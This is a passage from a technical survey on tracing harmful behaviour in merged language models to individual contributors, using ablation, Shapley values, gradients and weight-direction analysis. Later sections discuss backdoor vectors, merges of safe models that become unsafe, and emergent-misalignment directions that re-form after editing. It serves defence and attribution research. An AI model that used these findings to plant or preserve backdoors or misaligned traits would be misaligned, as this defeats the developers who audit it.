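When the Llama 2 models are merged with task arithmetic, removing the maths model lowers the GSM8K score by 5.6 points, but removing the code model raises it by 1.5 and removing the instruction model raises it by 12.0. The three leave-one-out effects add up to −7.9, even though the full merge scores 49.7 points above the base. All three models are better at maths than the base, so any two can largely make up for the loss of the third, but they also interfere with each other.

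### Layers, heads and neurons

After singling out a contributor, an investigator can use removal to narrow down which of its weight changes matter. Under task arithmetic, this means subtracting the contributor's change from one layer $\ell$ and leaving the rest of the merge as it was:

$$\theta^{(\ell)}_{\text{new}} = \theta^{(\ell)}_{\text{merged}} - \lambda_i \tau_i^{(\ell)}$$

Weight Patching, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, works in the other direction and on smaller pieces. It copies part of a fine-tuned model into the base and measures how much of the fine-tuned model's behaviour comes back. The pieces are attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and single neurons in the feed-forward layers. For a piece $c$, the score is

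$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ swapped in}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{fine-tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

averaged over many inputs. $F$ is an internal signal. Sun and colleagues compare the model's internal state with and without an instruction, take the average difference as a direction, and let $F$ measure how closely the state on a new input points that way.

They applied Weight Patching to simple instructions, such as answering in capital letters, in Llama models with 3 to 13 billion weights. For comparison, they also used activation patching, a standard method that copies over the values each part of a model computes. On the capital-letters task, activation patching picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while Weight Patching picked out neurons in the early layers. Disabling the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring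 the neurons recovered much more. The heads seem to pass on a signal that the changed neurons create, so a removal test could identify a part that transmits the behaviour but isn't its source.

Removing one small piece at a time can also understate its importance if other pieces compensate for its loss. Disabling a fairly small group of the early neurons made performance collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Testing every neuron in the 13-billion-weight model took about 20 days on three graphics cards. A shortcut estimates the effect by multiplying each weight's change by the gradient of $F$ with respect to that weight. This took 28 seconds but agreed with the exact method on only about half of the top 1,000 neurons.

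Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, found similar duplication in how models retrieve facts. They fine-tuned four models on invented film casts, then used the fine-tuned weights at some positions in a sentence and the base weights at others. The models could retrieve a co-star while reading the first actor's name or at the last word before the answer, and in some cases either one alone was enough. Using fine-tuned weights everywhere except those two places reduced accuracy to almost zero.

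Weight Patching needs two models of the same shape, which a base and a contributor always are. There is some evidence that its scores are useful for merges. Sun and colleagues used them to decide how much of each contributor to include in each head and neuron, and this gave the best average result in three of four combinations, with the largest gains in following instructions. But they did not study harmful behaviour, and the method depends on finding a reliable internal direction for that behaviour. In the running example, it would also miss C if the investigator copied C's weights into the base, where C has no effect. The investigator would have to copy them into a merge that already contains B.

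### Models built so that parts can come out

Some developers avoid rebuilding by keeping each contributor's weights separate. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a routed model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in which each data owner trains one expert. The owner starts from a shared public model, freezes all of it, including the attention layers, and adds only an expert and one row of the router. Developers combine the experts by placing them side by side and stacking their router rows. They can then remove a contributor by deleting its expert and router row, without having to change any other weight.

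To test this, Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news. The model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks stayed largely the same. The removal is exact only if nobody adjusts the router after combining the experts. Shi and colleagues describe an optional adjustment that tunes all the router's rows together, so the remaining rows may keep some influence from an expert that is later removed. Skipping this step lowered the average score slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

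Even exact removal does not make the experts' effects independent. Text that would have gone to the deleted expert now goes to others, which may handle it differently. Experts can also do more together than any of them does alone. On a group of nine multiple-choice tests, the public model scored 68.7, the best of the seven added experts scored 64.7 alone, and the combined model scored 70.8. The experts scored lower alone partly because Shi and colleagues tested each one without the public expert it had trained alongside. In *FlexMoRE* (2026), Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues paired each expert with the public one, which is closer to how people would use it. They also replaced most of the full-size experts with low-rank adapters, leaving the model with less than a third as many weights.

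Exact removal is harder for the later stages of training, which teach a model when to refuse. Morrison and colleagues found that freezing the shared layers no longer worked at these stages. Their tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use when the layers that read and produce words were frozen, compared with 46.4 when those layers could change. They therefore let each expert change some shared layers, then averaged the results. Deleting an expert from the finished model leaves its contribution to that average in place, so a clean removal requires averaging again without it and retraining the router. In the one comparison of this kind in their results, the model scored 94.0 on safety with the safety expert and 74.9 without it, a difference of 19.1 points. Adding the same expert alone to the starting model raised the score by 43.3 points.

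Another way to keep contributors separate is to leave the weights unchanged and put each contributor's skill in the input. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four soft prompts, each to imitate one expert model. Each prompt is a string of 256 learned vectors placed before the user's request, and deleting it removes that contributor completely. When they removed one prompt at a time, removing the instruction-following prompt lowered the score on its own test by 12.9 points. Used alone, that prompt had added 24.0 points, but the other three together could supply about half of that gain. Removing the maths prompt lowered the score on a science test by 6.5 points and raised the coding score by 1.9. Zhang and colleagues warn that prompts may still be unsafe in combination, even though the underlying model never changes.

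Some removable parts correspond to a subject instead of a contributor. In Ai2's *EMO* (2026), groups of experts specialise in topics such as health or politics during joint training. Keeping only the quarter of experts most relevant to a task lowers performance by about one point, but no group belongs to a particular contributor. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) creates a removable part deliberately, by letting selected training data update only a reserved set of weights and setting those weights to zero afterwards.

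In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) do something similar with already pretrained models, by moving hazardous knowledge into new experts that developers can delete. For one Qwen model, deleting them lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed the general-knowledge score by less than 3. Some of the hazardous knowledge stayed in the original experts and the shared layers, so they added a separate cleanup step. Further fine-tuning then raised the hazardous-biology score from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% for the best rival method.

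## Dividing a behaviour among contributors with Shapley values

In the running example, the leave-one-out effects add up to 58 points and the effects of each contributor alone add up to 23, but the behaviour to explain is 42 points. Neither total matches because a contributor's effect depends on which others are already in the merge, and each test covers only one such case. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is an average of the contributor's effect over all these cases. It began as a way to split a financial surplus fairly among the producers who made it together. Researchers have since used it to measure responsibility, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes.

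### Averaging over every order

Suppose a developer builds the merge one contributor at a time, starting from the base model, and tests the model after each step. A contributor's effect is the change in the score when it joins. Three contributors can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −3 | +15 | +30 |
| A, C, B | −3 | +42 | +3 |
| B, A, C | −14 | +26 | +30 |
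| B, C, A | −14 | +26 | +30 |
| C, A, B | 0 | +42 | 0 |
| C, B, A | −14 | +56 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −8 | +34.5 | +15.5 |

For example, in the order A, B, C, adding A lowers the score from 4 to 1, adding B raises it to 16 and adding C raises it to 46. Every order starts at the base model's score of 4 and ends at the full merge's score of 46, so the changes in each row add up to 42, and so do the contributors' average changes.

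The same averages come from a formula that uses the coalition scores directly:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w_s\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad w_s = \frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}$$

Here $S$ is any coalition without contributor $i$, $s$ is the number of its members, and the weight $w_s$ is the proportion of orders in which exactly those members join before $i$. With three contributors, it is 1/3 when $i$ joins first, 1/3 when $i$ joins last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways of joining second. For C this gives

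$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(3) + \tfrac{1}{6}(30) + \tfrac{1}{3}(30) = 15.5$$

C adds 0, 3 or 30 points to the score, depending on which other contributors are already present, and never its Shapley value of 15.5. The Shapley value divides the total among the contributors. A developer who wants to know what removing C would do needs the leave-one-out effect, which is 30 points.

### Whether the axioms suit harm

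The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule satisfying four desirable axioms: efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity. *Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 proof of this by Pradeep Dubey. The axioms are easy to accept for dividing profit, but less obviously suitable for dividing harm.

Efficiency means that the shares add up to the total. Dividing profit requires this because there is a fixed sum to pay out. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes, for image models, that a ranking is enough for some purposes, but shares that add up to the total directly determine how much to pay each contributor. Harm can also lead to costs that someone must pay in full.

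Efficiency is harder to defend when the goal is to find causes. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) adopts it because the paper's purpose is to divide up the group's blame, but it also reports an objection by the philosopher David Cooper. He compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, so that no single ingredient accounts for a definite amount of it. The 30 points that B and C produce only together are somewhat similar. Efficiency requires all of these points to be divided among the contributors, although the developer put B and C together.

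One could instead count the developer's choices as a player. *Who's responsible?* (2019) does something similar for ordinary training, dividing a model's performance between the learning algorithm and the training data. For a merge, the extra player could be the merging rule, with plain averaging used when that player is absent. This would double the number of models to test, but it seems worthwhile when the rule matters as much as it did in the Gemma merge.

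Symmetry means that two contributors with the same effect on every coalition get the same share. This is right for measuring effects, but it ignores differences in fault, such as when one supplier deliberately hid a flaw and another had no way of knowing about it. Friedenberg and Halpern handle part of this problem by changing the quantity before they divide it, so that blame falls as the cost of acting differently rises. In their example, a committee of seven votes down a bill that everyone agrees should pass. Two members vote the same way and expect the same consequences, but the one for whom changing her vote would have cost 2,000 units gets a blame score of 0.073, while the one for whom it would have cost 500 gets 0.120. The percentage of harmful requests a model complies with contains no information about what acting differently would have cost each supplier.

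The null-player axiom assigns a share of zero to a contributor that never changes the score. This matters at least as much for dividing harm as for dividing profit, since dropping the axiom could mean blaming a bystander. But whether a contributor counts as a bystander can depend on the merging rule. Under plain averaging, even a contributor identical to the base model lowers every other contributor's coefficient. If that makes the merged model safer, the identical contributor gets a negative share, as if it had protected the model.

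Additivity means that if a score is the sum of two others, a contributor's share of the sum is the sum of its shares. An investigator can therefore divide harmful answers about weapons and harmful answers about fraud separately, and each contributor's two shares will add up to its share of the combined count. The same holds for averages, so a contributor's share of a compliance rate is the average of its shares for each request. Harm is harder to add up than money, however, because a plain count gives a working bomb recipe and a mildly rude joke the same weight unless the investigator weights them differently.

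In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study software agents that act together in simulated tasks. They argue that an agent should never get more blame for changing its behaviour in a way that improves the joint result. Shapley values do not guarantee this property, and they prove that no rule can guarantee it while also satisfying efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom.

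The same problem can arise in a merge. Suppose C's supplier revises C, and the full merge now complies with 44% of the harmful requests instead of 46%, but C merged alone complies with 16% instead of 4%. If the other scores stay the same, C's share rises from 15.5 to 18.8, even though the released model has become slightly safer. The increase is partly fair, because C has become more dangerous on its own, but a supplier who cared only about its share would have a reason not to make the revision.

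### What a negative share means

A's share of −8 means that adding A lowers compliance by 8 points on average over the six orders. Because the score here measures harm, a negative share means that a model makes the system safer. If the score measured performance, as in *Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026), a negative share would mean that the model makes the system worse.

Friedenberg and Halpern never assign negative blame, because they assume that a group is at least as blameworthy as any smaller group within it. This assumption is reasonable for people who could have cooperated to prevent something, but it fails for merges. Adding A to B and C lowers the score from 60 to 46.

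The negative share makes percentages awkward. B and C together account for 50 points out of 42, which makes A responsible for −19% of the behaviour, B for 82% and C for 37%. Someone who has to split the harm between B and C alone could do it in several ways:

| Method | B's part | C's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compute all three shares, then drop A's and rescale | 69% | 31% |
| Keep A in every merge and count only B and C as players | 63% | 37% |
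| Leave A out of every merge | 73% | 27% |

None of these is a mistake. Keeping A in every merge makes sense if the developer would have used A anyway, whereas a merge without A is a model that nobody released. But C's share changes by ten percentage points although the evidence is the same, so a report should state which models counted as players and give the shares before any rescaling.

A negative share also does not prove that A is a good safety model, since A may simply have damaged the merge.

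### Banzhaf values

The Shapley formula gives more weight to some coalitions than to others. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, gives the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$, to every coalition a contributor could join. It has a simple interpretation: take the average score of all the models that contain the contributor and subtract the average score of all the models that do not. For B this is

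$$\frac{30+16+60+46}{4} - \frac{4+1+4+4}{4} = 38 - 3.25 = 34.75$$

| Contributor | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| A | −8 | −7.75 |
| B | 34.5 | 34.75 |
| C | 15.5 | 15.75 |
| Sum | 42 | 42.75 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values are close here, but they can differ more in other cases. Suppose any two of four contributors together add 40 points, while one alone adds nothing and a third or fourth makes no further difference. A contributor then matters only when it joins exactly one other, which is the case for three of the eight coalitions it could join. Its Banzhaf value is 3/8 of 40, or 15, so the four values add up to 60. The Shapley values are 10 each and add up to 40.

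Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated four agents, at least two of which had to change their behaviour to succeed. The Banzhaf values again added up to more than the loss the agents had caused. Blaming each agent for what it could have improved on its own gave every agent zero blame. When a change by one agent was enough, this method assigned more blame than the total loss.

Banzhaf values are a reasonable choice for ranking suspects, where the sum does not matter. They need rescaling to split a fixed amount, and there seems to be little reason to prefer the rescaled values to Shapley values.

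### Estimating the shares

Calculating exact Shapley values requires a model for every subset of contributors, which means eight models for three contributors, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Merging takes no training, so ten contributors are still manageable, but each merged model has to be run on the whole set of test requests. For larger merges, investigators have to estimate the values.

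The simplest estimate uses a random sample of orders. The investigator adds the contributors one by one in each order, tests the model after each step, and averages each contributor's changes across the orders. The changes in each order add up to the full total, so the estimated shares do too. The error depends on how much a contributor's effect varies between orders. In the running example, C's effects have a standard deviation of 14.5 points. With similar variation in a larger merge, 100 random orders would give a standard error of about 1.5 points. Taking the same number of samples from small, medium and large coalitions can reduce the error, because a contributor's effect often depends on how many others are present.

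Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, write the Shapley value as the difference between two weighted averages, one over coalitions that contain the contributor and one over coalitions that do not. For C, these averages are 27.3 and 11.8. With this formula, testing one coalition can improve the estimates for several contributors, and a refined version of the method updates all of them with every test. With $n$ contributors and $T$ tests, the bound on the variance shrinks roughly as $\log n/(T-n)$, compared with $n/T$ for sampling orders.

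Group testing also reuses each result. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic Model Optimization over Multiple Data Sources*, apply it to merged speech-recognition models. They merge random subsets of the models, score each merge, and use the scores to estimate the difference between every two models' Shapley values. Roughly speaking, if the merges containing one model score higher than those containing another, the first model's value is probably larger. They then look for values that fit these differences and add up to the total. For a given accuracy, the number of tests grows approximately as $n(\log n)^2$ instead of $2^n$, though for a handful of models, testing every subset can still take fewer tests.

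Some methods avoid building the coalitions at all. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, wanted to divide credit among nine sources of preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with one marked as better. Doing this directly would take 511 training runs, one for each non-empty combination of sources. They trained only nine models, one per source, and reconstructed the rest:

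$$\log \pi_S(y \mid x) \approx \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S}\big[\log \pi_i(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big] + c$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_i$ is the model trained on source $i$. The constant $c$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it does not affect which one ranks highest. The formula is exact for a model trained on one source after another if every stage of training reaches its optimum. Real training does not reach it, so Tamine and colleagues compared reconstructed scores with those of models they had trained, using combinations of three, six and nine sources and four base models. The error was never more than twice the difference between two training runs that differed only in random seed.

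The formula describes sequential training, and merging adds changes to weights, which is not the same as adding changes to log-probabilities. Using it for merges would still be convenient, because one could record each contributor's probabilities once and calculate everything else. It could also reproduce some harm that appears only in combination. Suppose a refusal leads a harmful answer by 4 in log-probability, and each of two contributors reduces that lead by 2.5. Either one alone leaves the refusal ahead, but together they put the harmful answer ahead by 1. The formula would miss a contributor like C if merging it alone left these probabilities unchanged, because it would then predict that C has no effect on B either. It also applies only to a fixed list of responses, so it cannot generate the answers a merged model would give.

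Estimation errors matter more when the shares represent blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that uncertainty about how the agents behave must never increase anyone's blame. They name this rule after the jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. They satisfy it by giving each agent the lowest share consistent with the evidence. In their simulations, using the best estimate of the agents' behaviour typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The safeguard prevented this but left more of the harm unassigned. An investigator with uncertain merge coefficients could do the same by calculating the shares for every plausible set of coefficients and reporting each contributor's lowest share.

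### Cases in which the players were models

Maiti and colleagues calculated Shapley values to check their method for choosing which models to merge, which looks for models that are good at different parts of a test. They used four mathematics models that others had fine-tuned from the same Llama model with about 7 billion weights. On their own, the four scored between 35.5% and 50.9% on a test of school mathematics in several languages. Four models have only 15 possible averages, so Maiti and colleagues could test them all. The two models the method favoured were also the strongest pair of contributors.

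The exercise shows that exact values are practical for a small merge, but some of its choices would not suit a study of harm. Maiti and colleagues also treated pairs and triplets of models as players. These overlap, since each model belongs to three pairs, and a pair's share mixes what its two members do together with what each does alone. The empty coalition is also hard to score, because zero models have no average. Setting its score to zero credits each model with its entire accuracy whenever it joins first, which would give even the weakest of the four nearly 9 points. A study of harm can avoid this by using the base model's score instead.

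Wei and colleagues computed Shapley values for five speech-recognition models, each trained on a different public set of Chinese recordings. They scored each merge as 1 minus its word error rate and chose new coefficients for each layer of every merge to get the best result. A model's Shapley value therefore measures what it adds for a developer who adapts the merge to whatever models are available. The values mostly rose with the models' average coefficients in the final merge, though one model had a slightly higher value than another despite a lower coefficient.

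That exception is weak evidence, because Wei and colleagues ran only ten group tests. Under their formula, chance differences in how often each model is drawn would strongly affect the estimates. Even if all the merges scored about the same, the estimated difference between two models would have a standard error of about 0.9 times the total, while the average share is only 0.2 times the total. The final fitting step may reduce this error, but testing all 31 merges would have removed it. Regardless of their result, merge coefficients are a poor guide to blame, because a small amount of a dangerous task vector can do more harm than a large amount of a harmless one.

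Feng and colleagues studied systems that keep their models separate, for example by routing each question to one model or having several models debate. They compared how well each model did alone with how much it added to the system. They measured contributions with leave-one-out effects, which they report correlate with exact Shapley values. In 12 of 15 combinations of model group and type of system, the two had no statistically significant relationship, and in the other three the correlation was at most 0.29. These figures may not apply to merged weights, but they are another reason to doubt that testing a model alone predicts its effect in combination.

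All three studies divided performance, not harm. Feng and colleagues came closest to dividing harm, since one of their twelve datasets, CoCoNot, tests whether models decline requests they should not fulfil. Tamine and colleagues mention finding the sources of undesirable behaviour as a use for their method, but they divided scores from models that rate the quality of responses. No published study seems to use Shapley values to divide a harmful behaviour among the contributors to a weight merge. The mathematics allows such a study, which for the three-way Gemma merge would require testing eight models on the same 330 harmful questions.

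### Harm that needs two contributors

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* shows experimentally that contributors that each pass safety tests can form an unsafe merge. In the simplest case, the base model and each of two contributors comply with 4% of harmful requests on their own, but the two contributors merged together comply with 50%. Testing each contributor alone attributes none of the 46-point increase to either. Leave-one-out attributes all 46 points to each, because removing either one returns compliance to 4%. The Shapley value attributes 23 points to each.

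An equal split is a sensible answer, but it conceals what happened. Two contributors get exactly the same shares if each independently adds 23 points, or if either one is enough to add all 46:

| How the 46 points arise | Each alone | Leave-one-out effect of each | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both contributors are necessary | 0 | 46 | 23 | +46 |
| Each adds half independently | 23 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
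| Either contributor is enough | 46 | 0 | 23 | −46 |

The right remedy depends on how the two contributors combine to produce the behaviour, which their shares of 23 each do not show. If both are necessary, removing either one eliminates the behaviour. If each adds half, removing one halves it. If either is enough on its own, removing only one has no effect.

The last column is the score with both contributors, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither. In a larger merge, this difference may change depending on which others are present. The Shapley interaction index averages it in much the same way as the Shapley value averages individual effects:

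$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

A positive index means that two contributors do more together than their separate effects would suggest, and a negative one means that they do less. With three contributors, the index is the plain average of the difference without the third contributor and the difference with it:

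| Pair | Third contributor absent | Third contributor present | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | +30 | +27 | +28.5 |
| A and B | −11 | −14 | −12.5 |
| A and C | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |

These numbers show exactly how C's share of 15.5 points arises. C adds nothing alone. It gets 15 points from its combination with B, which is half of the 30 points they produce together, and 1.5 points from its combination with A, which is half of the 3 points produced when C cancels A's protection of the base. It then loses 1 point, a third of the 3-point reduction that appears only when all three are present. Nearly all of C's share therefore comes from its combination with B. C's supplier could test C alone and find no harmful behaviour, so it would do better to look for whatever makes C amplify B.

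An investigator who has already tested every coalition can compute the index without more tests, but the index is less precise than the scores it comes from. Each difference combines four scores, so if their errors are independent and of similar size, its standard error is twice that of a single score. In a real test with 500 requests, an index of 1.5 points, like the one for A and C, could easily be due to sampling error.

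A pairwise index can also miss an interaction. Suppose again that any two of three contributors are enough to produce 46 points of harm and that one alone does nothing. For each pair, the difference is +46 when the third contributor is absent and −46 when it is present, so the index is zero for all three pairs. The Shapley values are 15.3 each, so the results look as if the three contributors had independently added equal amounts of harm. The scores of all eight models would reveal the real pattern, so for a merge this small an investigator should publish them alongside the shares and the indices.

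## Reading a contributor's weight changes

Ablation and Shapley values treat each contributor as a unit that is either in the merge or out of it. Someone who has the weight files can also examine a contributor's weight changes directly, either by calculating how far each task vector moves the behaviour score or by searching the vector for a recognisable pattern. Neither approach needs a new model for every coalition. Some pattern searches also don't need an input that triggers the behaviour, so they can help when nobody knows a backdoor's trigger.

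### Shares from the gradient

The gradient of the behaviour score, $\nabla v$, gives the rate at which the score changes as each weight changes. Multiplying each weight's change by its rate and adding up the results estimates a contributor's effect:

$$g_i = \lambda_i\,\tau_i \cdot \nabla v(\theta)$$

An investigator can use the same gradient for every contributor, so ten contributors require only one gradient and ten dot products, but exact Shapley values would require 1,024 models.

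The score has to change smoothly for this to work, which rules out a compliance rate, because it jumps whenever a model switches from refusing a request to answering it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses a margin instead. Each test prompt has one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length, both written in advance, and the margin is the average log-probability of the misaligned answers minus that of the aligned ones. The margin is a substitute for the behaviour and can disagree with it. The first training step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. But after full training, a judge found misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases for the insecure-code models and 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version.

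The estimate also depends on where one takes the gradient. Suppose the score is $x \cdot y$, one contributor moves $x$ from 0 to 1, and another moves $y$ from 0 to 1. The merge scores 1, while the base scores 0 and still scores 0 with only one contributor's change added. The gradient with respect to $x$ is $y$, and the gradient with respect to $y$ is $x$. At the base both gradients are 0, so neither contributor gets any share. At the merge both are 1, so the shares add up to 2, although the merge scores only 1.

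Averaging the gradient along the straight path from the base to the merge fixes the total. Let $\theta(t) = \theta_0 + t\sum_i \lambda_i\tau_i$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The chain rule gives the rate of change of the score along the path as a sum with one term per contributor, and integrating that sum gives

$$v(N) - v(\varnothing) = \sum_i \lambda_i \int_0^1 \tau_i \cdot \nabla v(\theta(t))\,dt$$

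Each term on the right is one contributor's share. In the example, $x$ and $y$ both equal $t$ along the path, so each gradient averages 1/2 and each contributor gets 1/2.

Economists call this the Aumann–Shapley rule. It is what the Shapley value becomes when every contributor is cut into many thin slices and all the slices are added in random order. At any point, the model contains roughly the same fraction of each contributor, so it stays close to the straight path. Machine-learning researchers call the same calculation integrated gradients. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) defines it for the features of an input, and *Restoring without Forgetting* (2026) applies it to the weights of an image-restoration model, along the line from a baseline model to a target model. For a merge, one must also split each weight's share among the contributors in proportion to how far each one moved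 it.

The table compares the choices on three invented scores. Each cell gives the share assigned to the contributor that moves $x$, then the share assigned to the one that moves $y$.

| Score | Gradient at the base | Gradient at the merge | Average along the path | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x \cdot y$ | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $x + y$, capped at 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
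| $x^2 \cdot y$ | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

With the capped score, either contributor is enough on its own, so both the gradient at the merge and leave-one-out give neither contributor any credit. With $x^2 \cdot y$, the path shares differ from the Shapley values. Shapley values use only models in which each contributor is fully present or absent, but the path also passes through weaker versions of the merge that nobody released. A supplier could reasonably object to a share that depends on those unreleased versions.

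In the running example, suppose each interaction grows in proportion to the amount of each contributor involved. The gradient at the base is then −3 for A, +26 for B and 0 for C, which are their effects alone. The gradient at the merge gives the leave-one-out effects of −14, +42 and +30. Averaging the gradient along the path gives the Shapley values of −8, +34.5 and +15.5.

Real models may not change so evenly. In the Gemma blends, the ToxiGen score fell so sharply at first that extending the slope of the first tenth would predict a total drop of 282 points instead of 43.2. A path average can account for such a sharp drop only if it includes enough points near it. The investigator can check this by comparing the sum of the shares with the measured change in the score. A large gap means that the average used too few points.

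One gradient is enough when the model behaves almost linearly between the base and the merge. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, bound the departure from linearity much as Song and Zheng do for averaged models, but for a model's outputs and for any mixing proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The mixed model's output differs from the same mixture of the two models' outputs by at most

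$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Lambda\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|^2$$

where $\Lambda$ caps the curvature along the line between them. A single gradient is therefore riskiest for contributors that changed a lot in training.

Nadaf's results are a reason not to use the gradient at the base. He took three published versions of Qwen2.5 14B that other researchers had made broadly misaligned by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. He then measured how closely their weight changes pointed along the margin's gradient at the base. The three models scored five to seven times lower than a first training step on insecure code, and also lower than a first step on harmless chat. The comparison is not entirely fair, because finished fine-tunes and single steps are different kinds of change, but an investigator who used this measure would have ranked harmless chat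 as more suspect than all three misaligned models. Nadaf did not test a path average.

Under TIES, a contributor can get a path share only for changes that survive trimming and the sign vote. In the earlier example with changes of +5, −2 and −2, the two contributors with changes of −2 lose the vote and get no share at that weight, even though their changes would take effect if the first contributor were absent.

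### Comparing with a known harmful direction

Instead of asking what a task vector does to a score, an investigator can check whether it resembles a change already known to be harmful. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, define a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task:

$$b = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

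Subtracting a clean model's weight changes from a backdoored model's should cancel the changes both needed for the task, but in practice it leaves much besides the backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues found that task vectors for the same image task have a cosine of only about 0.55. At that cosine, two clean models differ by about 95% of a task vector's length, so the difference between a backdoored model and an independently trained clean one is probably largely ordinary variation between training runs. Training both models with the same random seed and the same order of examples should reduce this variation.

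Given a good $b$, dividing the merged model's change along it among the contributors is easy, because dot products add up:

$$\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\tau_i\Big)\cdot b = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\tau_i \cdot b)$$

This shows how much of the pattern each contributor brought into the merge. To find out whether the pattern affects the merged model's behaviour, an investigator can subtract a multiple of $b$ from the merged weights and rerun the tests. This experiment needs the two controls that Ilharco and colleagues used in their toxicity experiment, which are subtracting a random vector of the same size and checking the model's ordinary abilities.

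Pawlak and colleagues tested subtraction as a defence when nobody knows the real backdoor. They merged one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones, each with a coefficient of 0.1, then subtracted a backdoor vector made with an unrelated trigger, a plain white square. The attack's success rate fell from 27.3% to 20.7% on one dataset and from 84.0% to 66.8% on another, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than half a percentage point. Against the strongest attack they tested, the success rate fell only from 99.99% to 99.83%. A small change after subtracting an unrelated backdoor vector is therefore poor evidence that the merge is clean.

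Subtracting more of the vector would probably remove more of the backdoor, but it would also damage the model. Zhu and colleagues argue that the weights behind a backdoor are hard to separate from those the model needs for its proper tasks. They instead train an additional task vector to suppress backdoors and blend it into the merge. This may repair the model, but it does not identify which contributor caused the problem.

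The same contrast can isolate a trait such as malice. An investigator would fine-tune one copy of the base model towards the trait and another towards its opposite, then subtract one set of weight changes from the other to cancel the changes in format and vocabulary common to both. Paul (2026) came close to this in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, training adapters for a small Llama model on human preference data with the preferences reversed. Some adapters learned to prefer the more harmful of two answers and others the less helpful one, with all other settings the same. The main axis along which their weight changes varied separated the two groups perfectly. It explained 20.6% of the variation and was unrelated to how long the adapters had trained. However, this axis distinguishes harmful training from unhelpful training rather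 than from safe training.

A contrast can also pick up the wrong difference. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) estimates a misalignment direction from a model's internal activity on 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, and notes that the direction may partly encode the answers' content or style. Nadaf controlled for this by giving the model the same answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. About 82% of the resulting pattern lay outside a similar pattern for writing style.

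Even a well-chosen direction may fail the subtraction test, so a failure doesn't show that the direction is unimportant. When Nadaf removed his pattern from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, though the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. But three attempts to edit the tendency out of the weights after training left it in place. In the clearest case, about 97% of the pattern formed again in the space the edit had cleared.

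### Main directions of a weight change

An investigator with no harmful direction to compare against can look for whatever stands out in the weight change itself. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, which writes the change to a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top$$

Each piece responds to one input pattern, $v_k$, by adding a direction, $u_k$, to the output, scaled by the piece's strength, $\sigma_k$. The pieces come in order of strength, strongest first. If fine-tuning taught a model to do something unusual when it reads a trigger, one of the first few pieces may well cause the behaviour.

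Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to detect unusual requests. In each layer, they take the top 20 output directions from the last matrix of the attention part and the top 20 from the last matrix of the feed-forward part. They run ordinary conversations through the model and record the range of cosines between its activations and each direction. They then flag any later request that produces a cosine outside the range for its direction.

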